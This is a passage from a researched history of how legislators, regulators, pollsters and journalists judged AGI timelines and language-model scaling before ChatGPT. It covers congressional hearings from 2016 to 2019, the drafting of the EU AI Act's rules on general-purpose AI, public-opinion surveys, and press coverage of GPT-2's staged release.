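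Brockman understated the consequences of AGI more clearly than he understated its timing. His written testimony predicted that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's world than today's world differs from that of the 1500s, and asked what people would do as work became a smaller part of life. But when Lipinski asked what AI would do to employment, Brockman said that the internet had both created and destroyed jobs and that AI would be "no different". Lipinski may have had only near-term AI in mind, but a member who listened without reading the written testimony would have come away expecting much less change than it predicted.

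Different audiences probably account for much of the contrast. A donor is more likely to pay for something that sounds close, while a committee may dismiss a witness who sounds like science fiction, a subject members raised repeatedly that morning. Caution seems to explain the difference on dates better, and the cautious version has also held up better. But Brockman could have given a number, or a range of his colleagues' numbers, and been just as careful. OpenAI did not tell Congress how strongly some of its own people believed the conclusion of the argument it presented.

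### Why siding with the majority was reasonable

Legislators who cannot judge a technical argument have to judge the people making it, and most of the usual signs of credibility favoured the GAO over OpenAI. The GAO works for Congress and had no AI system to promote. OpenAI was less than three years old, existed to make AGI go well, and had produced the key statistic itself. Comstock's "decades" also fairly summarised what the field believed, since the 2016 survey of researchers had produced a date of 2061.

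The history of AI supported the same conclusion. Carbonell listed a series of methods that had dominated the field and then fallen out of favour, and described the current enthusiasm as the "third coming" of neural networks. Moreover, Brockman's evidence showed that developers were using far more computing power, but it did not measure what the resulting systems could do. OpenAI would not publish its scaling law for language models for another year and a half.

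However, the majority's case was weaker than it looked. Persons said in his written answers that the GAO's assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI", so the study lent authority to "decades if at all" without having looked closely at the question. The study drew on a 2017 meeting of experts, and Foster complained that in AI even year-old opinions were somewhat dated. He wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members quick technical advice until they stopped funding it in the 1990s. The other experts also did not all share one forecast. In a written answer Li questioned whether the distinction between AI and AGI made sense, and Carbonell gave no date.

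The two positions were also closer than they sounded, since a person can believe both that AGI is unlikely for decades and that nobody can rule it out sooner. If a member had taken Persons, Li and Carbonell each to mean a 2% chance of AGI within ten years, and Brockman to mean 20%, the average would have been 6.5%. That is too low to justify reorganizing the government, but high enough to justify spending a little to find out more, particularly when the experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten. Members could reasonably side with the majority on the date. Their lack of interest in measurement is harder to defend, because measurement would have cost little and helped to show who was right.

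### The hearing of June 2019

The full House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology returned to AI exactly a year later, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. This hearing, *Artificial Intelligence: Societal and Ethical Implications* (2019), had a different subject, and most of the testimony was about harm that AI was already doing. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, had tested an Amazon face-analysis product and found an error rate of 0% for white men and 31% for women of colour. Legislators could understand that result and act on it without relying on a forecast.

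Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, kept to the committee's subject, whereas Brockman had spent most of his time on AGI the year before. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, discussed only pattern recognition that companies were already using or soon would be. His spoken statement covered software that interprets images, audio and video, and did not mention GPT-2. Language models did come up when Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, cited research finding that training one had produced as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes. Clark also testified before the House Intelligence Committee that month. Clark (2019), in *Written testimony of Jack Clark*, included text among the kinds of fake media that AI could generate. Congress was therefore hearing about machine-written text mainly as a source of disinformation, not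 as a sign of what larger models might do.

Clark repeated the 300,000-fold figure in his testimony to the science committee and concluded that AI might progress faster than people intuitively expect. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had read the testimony, compared the figure with the twelvefold growth that Moore's law would have produced. He used it to introduce what he called "the Skynet question", after the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and asked what Congress should do about a future in which AI runs much of people's lives. Buolamwini answered that worrying about conscious machines can distract from badly trained ones, such as pedestrian detectors that miss children more often than adults. Beyer accepted this, but said that good leaders also look at the long term.

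Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, went further than any witness. He said that a new level of intelligence was coming, as it had when modern humans arrived among the Neanderthals, "only we are the Neanderthal". He put this more than a decade away and thought genetic engineers might produce it before computer scientists did. So at least one legislator already expected machines or engineered animals to surpass people, though he had no reason to think it urgent.

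Only OpenAI's witnesses made tracking progress their main request in these years, though others wanted tests of particular systems.

| Hearing | Witness | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2016 | Brockman | Fund basic research, run contests, monitor and forecast progress, work with industry on safety |
| June 2018 | Persons | Share data, develop standards, supervise trials of new products, retrain workers |
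| June 2018 | Brockman | Measure progress, lay the groundwork for international coordination |
| June 2018 | Li | Fund university research and education, bring in other disciplines and underrepresented groups |
| June 2018 | Carbonell (in writing) | Give the existing research agencies more money, train more AI researchers |
| June 2019 | Whittaker | Require impact assessments and disclosure, limit trade secrecy, protect whistleblowers |
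| June 2019 | Clark | Test and forecast AI systems, disclose what agencies buy, fund research across disciplines |
| June 2019 | Buolamwini | Record whom studies leave out, tax large technology companies 0.5% of revenue for public-interest research |
| June 2019 | Georgia Tourassi, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Study ethics alongside the technology, as the Human Genome Project did, and test systems at national laboratories |

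Clark said he wanted a publicly funded "weather forecasting service" for AI. When Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio asked about deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings of real people, Clark replied that anyone reading the research could have started that conversation two years earlier. Brockman had described deepfakes to the same committee in his written testimony of 2018. Clark told Beyer that the government should build institutions while AI was still fairly weak, so that they would be ready for much more powerful systems. Two and a half years after Brockman first asked the Senate for something similar, Clark said that "we lack that infrastructure today".

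## Government strategies and draft laws written before 2023

Strategies and draft laws are better evidence of what a government thought important than a question about AGI from a member of Congress to a witness. Officials spend months writing these documents and usually commit to some action in them, while a question commits the government to nothing. The documents are weaker evidence of what any one official believed, because many people negotiate the wording and drop what they cannot agree on. A law also consists mostly of rules, and its drafters need a forecast only if a rule depends on one.

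The European Union's AI Act is the most useful example, since officials wrote successive drafts of it both before and after ChatGPT's release.

### The AI Act as the Commission proposed it

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3 came out. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, then each decide on amendments and negotiate a common text.

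The proposal classified AI systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider had in mind. Software that screens job applicants would have faced strict requirements, but a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

That works well for a program that reads X-rays. But suppose a large company sells a general-purpose language model, and a small firm adapts it to advise doctors. Under the proposal, the small firm would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, including those about training data it had never seen. The company that trained the model would have had few or no duties.

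Respondents to the Commission's public consultation pointed this out within four months. One was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, whose *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August. According to a reader's commentary, *Literature note on Future of Life*, the institute used GPT-3 as an example of bias because the model often linked Muslims with violence. The institute wanted providers to assess the risks of all of a system's intended uses.

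Six days later, researchers at Cambridge and Valencia published their own response, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They named GPT-3 and DeepMind's MuZero as early examples of general-purpose systems. They could not tell from the proposal whether the original developer or the firm that adapted the system would have to comply, and they urged the Commission to settle this "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

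Clarke and colleagues also objected that the Commission could add new high-risk uses only within eight areas already on its list. They described a digital assistant that gave people financial, legal or medical advice, which did not seem to fall into any of those areas. ChatGPT was released fifteen months later, and many people came to use chatbots in much this way.

The respondents expected general-purpose models to become more capable and more common. They argued for new rules on the grounds that many products would depend on a few models and inherit their faults. This argument did not depend on human-level AI being near, or on scale producing it.

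### Noticed, then exempted

A different country chairs the Council's meetings every six months and drafts the compromises. Slovenia held this presidency in late 2021. Its draft of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), was the first official version of the Act with an article on general-purpose AI, and the article exempted such systems. The presidency explained that selling or using one "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. A firm that put the system to a regulated use would become responsible for it.

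Uuk describes the Slovenian draft as the first hint that the Act's structure had a gap. The draft was also an attempt to settle the question in the developers' favour. Uuk leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied for the rules that eventually passed, and his account makes the process that led to them look more direct than it was.

Still, the drafters clearly knew that the technology existed. In the same document, they rewrote the explanation of what counts as AI to mention "generative AI systems (such as text, video or images)", a year before the phrase became widely known.

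The Commission defended its approach when Science|Business, a research policy news service, reported on the criticism. A spokesman confirmed that the Act would focus on the intended use of AI rather than "the technology as such", and said that the Commission could update the list of high-risk uses if new ones caused concern. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute replied that lawmakers would then have to keep amending the law. His colleague Jared Brown argued that the exemption would shift the burden from large American and Chinese technology companies to the small European firms that used their models.

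Some experts agreed with the Commission, including Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. He belonged to a new research centre there for general-purpose models, which its founders called foundation models. He told Science|Business that the stakes were high and that such infrastructure would be hard to change once companies had built on it, but he thought it sensible to begin with particular applications. "We don't yet even know how to evaluate or characterise these foundation models," he said. Governments that took the models seriously in 2021 could therefore still have a respectable reason not to regulate them.

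### The drafts of 2022

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, would have made any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose meet many of the requirements for high-risk AI, covering risk management, training data, documentation, accuracy and security. These would have applied even if the provider sold only a pre-trained model for the customer to fine-tune.

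The draft made two large exceptions, one for small and medium-sized companies and one for any provider that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. Providers could also check their own compliance.

The French drafters justified these duties as a fair division of responsibility between the companies that make AI and those that build on it. They did not mention scale, training compute or what later models might be able to do. Their definition included any system meant for "generally applicable functions", such as image and speech recognition, so ordinary transcription software could have counted. They were thinking about components at least as much as ever larger language models.

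Lawmakers could have learned about scaling from the Future of Life Institute's briefing *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It named GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, the last two of which were at most two months old, and included a graph of the compute used to train such systems. The institute wrote that growing computing resources were making these systems more useful commercially. It also warned that they often surprised their own developers. For example, GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs.

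The institute asked for more than the French presidency had offered. It wanted outside bodies to check general-purpose systems before they went on sale, and developers to assess foreseeable misuse. It also proposed that the Act cover such systems by default, and credited Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, with already having suggested a version of this. So at least one legislator had taken up the issue by the spring of 2022.

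By autumn the question was contentious in Brussels. On 25 October ten civil society groups called for duties on the developers of general-purpose systems, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). The groups noted that only a handful of companies, all with enormous computing power, made such systems. The Mozilla Foundation called the matter "hotly debated" in an undated article. The article probably predates ChatGPT's release, since it opens by listing GPT-3, DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion but not ChatGPT.

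Governments settled the text of the Council's final position before ChatGPT's release, although ministers adopted it on 6 December 2022, six days after the release. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported on 15 November that the Czech presidency had sent out the final version for ambassadors to endorse on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* confirms that the Council adopted its position that day.

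It was also less demanding than the French draft. According to a press release from the Council of the EU (2022), some of the requirements for high-risk AI would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted the public, studied the likely effects and written a further legal act setting out how they would apply. Governments had accepted that developers should have some duties but saw no need to decide quickly what those duties were.

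### What changed after ChatGPT

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators, and that Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 was the first draft to take full account of them. Parliament wanted to impose duties on every developer of a foundation model, whatever the model's eventual use.

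Even then, several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's position in the autumn. Gstrein and colleagues call general-purpose AI one of the most controversial subjects of the negotiations. The institutions reached a deal that December after a 36-hour session.

| Date | Text | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
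| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian draft | Exempt, unless someone puts it to a regulated use |
| 13 May 2022 | French draft | Many high-risk requirements, unless the provider rules out high-risk uses |
| 18 November 2022 | Council's position, formally adopted on 6 December | Some high-risk requirements, with details to follow |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT's release | |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for developers of foundation models, whatever the use |
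| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, stricter ones for the most capable |

Under the final law, developers of general-purpose models must document their models, give firms that build on the models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source developers have fewer duties. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later.

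The stricter tier is the clearest addition made after ChatGPT's release. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3's. The Slovenian and French drafts had no such threshold and put a translation tool in the same category as the world's largest language model. The closest earlier proposal came from Clarke and colleagues, who suggested in 2021 that the EU's public database of AI systems might one day record the computing resources used to develop each system.

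Uuk argues that the gap in the Act was already known and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". The dates support him. Without ChatGPT, the law would probably still have included some provision on general-purpose AI, since the Council had already agreed on it, but the duties would have been weaker and come later. Gstrein and colleagues' remark about surprise is also fair if it refers to how widely and quickly people adopted ChatGPT. Anyone who had followed the drafts would already have known that such systems existed.

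### The White House in 2016

The Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, seven months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Officials had held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information, according to insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

The administration believed AGI was decades away, although narrow systems were advancing quickly, according to *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence in newly released report* (Conditt, 2016). Officials said they shared this view with a consensus of industry experts. They concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy, because the sensible near-term steps were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified.

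Large language models did not exist when the White House published its reports on AI in 2016. Officials attributed recent progress to more powerful computers, larger datasets and better methods, but they did not extrapolate any trend in computing power. They focused on driverless cars, fairness, safety and the supply of skilled workers. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) complained that officials had "punted" most of the bigger questions to future legislators.

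They did recommend that officials track progress toward important AI milestones and report on it to the administration's leaders, and that companies tell the government if they expected to reach one soon. Greg Brockman asked the Senate for something very similar the following month.

In December 2016 the White House published a follow-up report on automation. Officials thought AGI was decades away, but they expected machines to "continue to reach and exceed human performance on more and more tasks" over the next twenty years. They saw employment as the urgent problem and called for aggressive action to help workers who lost out. Members of Congress also kept returning to employment in the hearings.

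Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the October report for passing on a comparison between AI and advances in mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He guessed that the report's drafters knew better and wanted to avoid alarming the public.

He offered no evidence for this. A simpler explanation is that officials took their view from AI researchers. Those surveyed in 2016 also thought human-level AI was decades away, and although the results weren't published until 2017, officials had consulted similar researchers.

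### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, finished its work in March 2021, ten months after GPT-3 was released. It should have been the official body most likely to see the importance of scaling.

NSCAI's *Final Report* said that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult", because few people five years earlier would have expected programs to write text almost indistinguishable from a person's, and it cited the GPT-3 paper for this. The same paper showed that loss, at least, was predictable, but the report did not use that result in that passage.

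Instead, they expected researchers to concentrate over the next ten years on building existing knowledge into AI systems, finding new ways for them to learn, and combining different techniques in hybrids. They cited a December 2020 event that Gary Marcus co-hosted as a guide to expert debate at the time, and their forecast resembles his views much more than OpenAI's. They described AI so far as having "narrow and deep competencies" and gave no date for anything more general.

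The commissioners considered talent the most essential requirement for AI, ahead of data, hardware and algorithms. They took this framework from work by Andrew Moore, a witness at the 2016 Senate hearing. Ilya Sutskever had abandoned a similar ranking by mid-2017.

The commissioners seem not to have fully understood what was new about GPT-3. In a footnote, they listed the need for large amounts of labelled data as a weakness of machine learning, even though GPT-3 had not needed them.

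The commissioners still saw "no AI slowdown in sight", and they wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI by 2025. Their urgency came from competition with China and the value of AI that already worked. Few of their recommendations depended on any opinion about AGI.

### The United Kingdom's strategy

The British government went further than either American body. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said that AI "may be one of the most important innovations in human history". It named compute, people, data and finance as key drivers of progress over the coming decade, and promised a review of how much compute the country needed.

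The government also addressed AGI directly, fourteen months before ChatGPT was released. It wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, where "non-aligned" means pursuing goals that people do not share. It promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely and to assess long-term safety across departments.

Only two of the 39 actions in the strategy's summary deal with long-term safety or catastrophe. One was for the UK Government to set up teams within six months to look ahead and improve its awareness of AI safety. The other, work on how to "mitigate catastrophic risks", was in the slowest group, planned for the next twelve months and beyond. Most of the other actions concern skills, data, investment, trade and the spread of AI through the economy, and none mentions language models.

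Ministers gave no date or probability for AGI, so the sentence about taking the risk seriously shows only that people in government had heard of the idea and that nobody had insisted on removing that line.

### Asking officials directly

Officials answer a survey individually, which avoids the problem of collective drafting. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of local US policymakers conducted in 2022 and again in 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's release. Noemi Dreksler and Baobao Zhang, who worked on the paper, had also surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019.

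The officials reported concern, optimism and uncertainty about AI. They expected it to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, but also to benefit innovation and infrastructure. Many felt unprepared and poorly informed. These descriptions cover both years, so they are only partial evidence of what officials thought before ChatGPT.

Still, the answers resemble the policy documents. The officials worried mainly about social harms that people already associated with social media and existing software. They could have had these worries without expecting AI to become much more capable.

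City and county officials do not write national strategies, so their views cannot stand in for those of the White House or the European Commission. Hatz and colleagues' results are more informative about how far knowledge had spread. In 2021, a senior official in London could ask a specialist about AGI, whereas local officials had to rely much more on what they happened to read.

### What silence can mean

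Drafters may leave AGI or large language models out of a document because they have never heard the argument that these matter, because they have heard it and doubt it, or because they accept it but have more urgent business. The document looks the same in each case, so to identify the reason a historian needs to know what people had told the drafters and how the drafters defended their choices.

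After the consultation responses arrived in August 2021, ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation for the draft AI Act's omission of general-purpose models. It is less clear whether ignorance explains their omission from the original proposal. Uuk thinks the Commission did not fully anticipate models that could serve thousands of applications. But its officials had listed "content" among the possible outputs of an AI system, so they had at least considered programs that write or draw. They were also adapting the EU's product safety law, which is based on what a product is for. That approach could have led them to leave out general-purpose models even if they had known the research on scaling.

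Doubt best explains the White House's position, because officials said they thought AGI was far off and gave their reasons. Britain's limited attention to AGI looks more like a choice of priorities. Ministers acknowledged the risk, assigned it a small amount of work and devoted the rest of the strategy to growth. The American commission is harder to classify, because its members knew about the most important language model of the time and expected rapid progress, but seem to have expected that progress to come from different methods.

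Whether a strategy mentions AGI can be a misleading sign of how seriously the government took it. One determined adviser can get a sentence about AGI into a sixty-page strategy if colleagues think it harmless. Promising a budget, a deadline or a legal duty is better evidence, since someone usually has to argue for it against other uses of the money or time.

The European drafts are the most revealing by that measure, because officials revised the same law as their circumstances changed. In May 2022 lawmakers already had a briefing that named the leading models, showed the growth in compute and warned of unexpected abilities. In November their governments, acting through the Council, postponed the details. ChatGPT's release then did more to increase the number of people who had tried the technology than to add to what was known about it. Within seven months of the release, Parliament had voted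 for duties that the Council had postponed.

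## Opinion polls and press coverage

Officials drafting a law could consult a specialist, but most people knew AI from films, the news and the gadgets they owned. Surveys show fairly well what people had heard of and what worried them, but they reveal much less about what people expected, because few pollsters asked when they thought advances in AI would happen.

### The public's dates for human-level machines

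The best exception is a survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran from 6 to 14 June 2018 through the polling firm YouGov. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary*, the sample was nationally representative. The survey closed twelve days before Barbara Comstock told a congressional hearing that AGI was decades away.

Zhang and Dafoe defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, including answering the subtle common-sense questions that travel agents get. The median respondent put the chance of this at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The answers gave a 50% chance by 2026 when combined in the same way as those in the 2016 survey of researchers, which had given a 50% chance by 2061.

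Part of this gap could come from the definitions, since the researchers were asked about machines that beat people at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted this mattered much. Their chapter on the forecasts, the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, describes a July 2017 pilot survey that supposedly used the researchers' definition and got similar answers. But the wording it gives is about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much lower bar.

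Zhang told the Future of Life Institute that the team planned to survey researchers again and hoped for more comparable results. The late 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is a better comparison because its definition was close to the one given to the public, and the researchers still gave 2060. The question format doesn't explain the gap either, because the public gave probabilities for fixed years, and that format produced later dates among researchers.

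Americans gave much earlier dates than researchers did, but this doesn't mean they had noticed scaling. There was little to notice in June 2018, because OpenAI had not yet published its scaling law for language models.

Respondents also seem to have used percentages loosely. Zhang and Dafoe asked them about fifteen global risks, each of which could badly affect at least a tenth of the world's population. On average, respondents gave the use of weapons of mass destruction a 49% chance within ten years, and their estimates for all fifteen risks add up to about eight such disasters in a decade. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* suggests that people may have tended to choose the middle option, 40–60%. Someone who answers "about half" to most questions about the next ten years will also give human-level machines about even odds by 2028.

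Technical knowledge does not appear to explain the early dates. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious than the rest, giving a median probability of 73% by 2068, compared with 88%. In a separate study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, AI experts were also more cautious, giving a median date of 2061, compared with 2039 for readers of a news article about AI.

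The respondents' answers about harm are hard to reconcile with the dates they predicted for high-level machine intelligence. Asked about its long-run effect, 34% expected it to be bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", described as possible human extinction. Only 26% expected it to be good. Yet respondents rated harm from AI over the next ten years among the least likely and least damaging of the fifteen risks. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have expected the machines soon and the harm later. The same pattern would appear if people answered each question separately, with no particular forecast in mind.

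Polls since ChatGPT's release have produced even shorter timelines. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which summarizes a later American poll, gives median predictions of two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence. Most specialists would treat AGI and human-level AI as nearly the same, so the labels influenced the answers.

The public's forecast of 2026 may still prove closer to the truth than the researchers' forecast of 2060, since many forecasters now expect human-level AI within a few years. That would be weak evidence of foresight, because educated members of the public did far worse than the other participants when the organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament tested them on questions with checkable answers.

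### What people had heard of

In 2017 the European Commission interviewed nearly 30,000 people face to face in the 28 EU countries for its Eurobarometer survey. Innovators Magazine reported that 68% thought robots and AI were good for society. Even more, 88%, agreed that robots and AI "require careful management". But fewer than half had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, so more than a third of all respondents must have agreed without having come across the subject recently.

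The statement was easy to agree with. It paired AI with robots, which everyone has heard of, and few people would argue for careless management of any technology. Zhang and Dafoe tested the wording in their American survey by randomly showing people a version about AI, robots or both. Overall 82% agreed, with no detectable difference between the versions. The 88% therefore probably reflects a general attitude to new machines more than knowledge of AI.

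By 2019 nearly everyone in Britain had heard of AI. The business department (BEIS) polled 2,467 people that April for its *AI PR survey*, and 7% had never heard of AI, 63% said they knew something about it and 12% said they knew a lot. But in 2017 only 9% of the British public had heard of "machine learning", the method behind nearly all the progress in AI.

Americans in 2018 mainly recognized AI in products that talked or moved. Given a list of products that all used AI, 63% of those asked about AI picked virtual assistants and 56% picked driverless cars, but most did not pick Google Search or Google Translate. Some respondents were not paying attention, since only 68% of those asked about robotics picked industrial robots. Even so, most people did not connect AI with translation, the task on which Google researchers had first demonstrated the Transformer.

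Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* and found a widespread belief that AI would have a significant impact on society. This finding does not show when people expected the impact or what kind of system they thought would cause it.

### Concern and use before and after ChatGPT

Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked almost the same question about concern over AI since 2021. Its surveys are the most useful series for this period because one took place just before ChatGPT became widely known.

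| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Had heard "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | no figure |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 26% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 33% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | no figure |

The first survey, Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, reached 10,260 adults eighteen months after GPT-3 came out. It covers six technologies that futurists, ethicists and policy advocates were discussing widely: facial recognition, algorithms that detect false information, driverless cars, brain implants, gene editing and robotic exoskeletons. It does not cover programs that write. The pollsters had looked for technologies that might remake society, so their list suggests that language models were getting little attention outside the field.

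The second survey ran from 12 to 18 December 2022, starting twelve days after ChatGPT's release, so it is not strictly a "before" measurement. Even so, Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows almost no change in concern from the year before, though the 2021 question was not quite identical, as it referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) and OODA Loop show that concern rose by 14 points in 2023. When Pew Research Center asked again in June 2026, the share who were concerned was still 52%, although AI had become far more capable. Concern seems to have risen when people noticed AI, rather than in step with its progress.

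Greater awareness does not fully explain the rise in concern. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew by only 7 points, while concern within that group rose by 16 points. By contrast, better-informed people in Europe in 2017 were more positive than others, according to the European Commission's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (2017).

Other surveys show less change. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes mixed views much like those in its 2022 survey. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 60% of respondents were positive about robots and AI at work. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so its results may be more sensitive to a shift in the balance between the two.

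Use is harder to measure, because people often don't know when they are using AI. In a December 2022 Pew survey, 28% of Americans said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, and 44% said less than several times a week. Only 51% knew that spam filters use AI, and 57% knew that playlist recommendations do. Four years earlier, a Gallup poll found that 85% of Americans used products containing AI. Pew's question about use therefore partly measures whether people recognize AI.

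People at least know when they are using a chatbot. MarketingProfs reported an Ipsos poll of 1,008 Americans in April 2023, in which 16% had used a program such as ChatGPT or an image generator and 71% were concerned about AI's effects on jobs and society. Most of the people who were concerned must therefore not have used such a program. The 71% looks higher than Pew's 52% mainly because Ipsos did not ask people to weigh their concern against their excitement.

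In December 2022, Pew Research Center asked Americans who had heard of AI that writes news articles whether it was an advance for the news media. According to *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence*, 16% called it a major advance and 45% said it was no advance at all. By contrast, 59% of those who had heard of AI that predicts protein structures called it a major advance. The low rating for news-writing AI does not necessarily show that the public dismissed language models, because someone could be astonished that a machine can write an article and still think it bad for journalism.

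### What newspapers covered

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph's optimism about AI on a five-point scale and marked which of fifteen hopes and concerns it expressed.

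Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or concern if at least one of the three workers marked it. They checked this rule on one concern, military uses, and found that about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that concern. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed those errors but missed 41% of the real cases.

Coverage was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. The share of AI articles mentioning the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years, and the pair found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015. However, they counted only 231 mentions of this fear in thirty years of the newspaper.

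The study's categories included disappointment at slow progress but not surprise at fast progress. The study therefore shows that readers increasingly came across the idea of dangerous AI, but not whether journalists told them to expect it soon. It also ends a year before the Transformer was introduced.

British coverage a little later was mostly about products. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. The Reuters Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports that nearly 60% of articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones to running shoes. A third relied on industry sources, mostly senior executives, six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of articles. Academics made up about 17% of the sources, according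 to the institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*.

The journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem. In a later article, *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, Brennen and two co-authors argued that such reporting leads readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a loose collection of technologies that can supposedly solve almost anything. A reader with that expectation could easily have told a pollster that machines would do nearly every job by 2028 without having read anything about training compute.

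In *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, published in The Gradient, Gary Marcus blamed researchers as well as the press, writing that leading figures in AI had encouraged hype since the field began. He guessed from a glance at retweets that about 75 people had read one breathless story for each person who read the critique of it he wrote with Ernest Davis. Marcus was an interested party, though corrections plausibly do get less attention than the stories they correct.

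### GPT-2 and the model "too dangerous" to release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

The headlines were less tentative. Cockburn (2019) called the software "too dangerous to make public" in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, an article in The Independent. A commentary on Zeus News lists a Wired headline with the same phrase and a Guardian headline, "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse." The words "too dangerous" do not appear in OpenAI's announcement, and none of these headlines was about OpenAI's expectation that performance would keep rising with more compute and data.

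*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and did not deserve the coverage, and some thought OpenAI had withheld it for publicity. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* reported Matt Gardner's objection that journalists had seen the results under embargo while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

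The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the GPT-2 results "interesting but not surprising" in TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019). He thought any of dozens of equally strong groups might have produced them within a month or two. This was roughly right as a forecast about the field. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August more than five groups had told the company they had replicated the model, and that Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large.

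But the result was more significant than "not surprising" suggests. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* disputes most critics' view that GPT-2 was a minor improvement, citing its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.6 equally likely words. The previous best was 99, and people score between 1 and 2.

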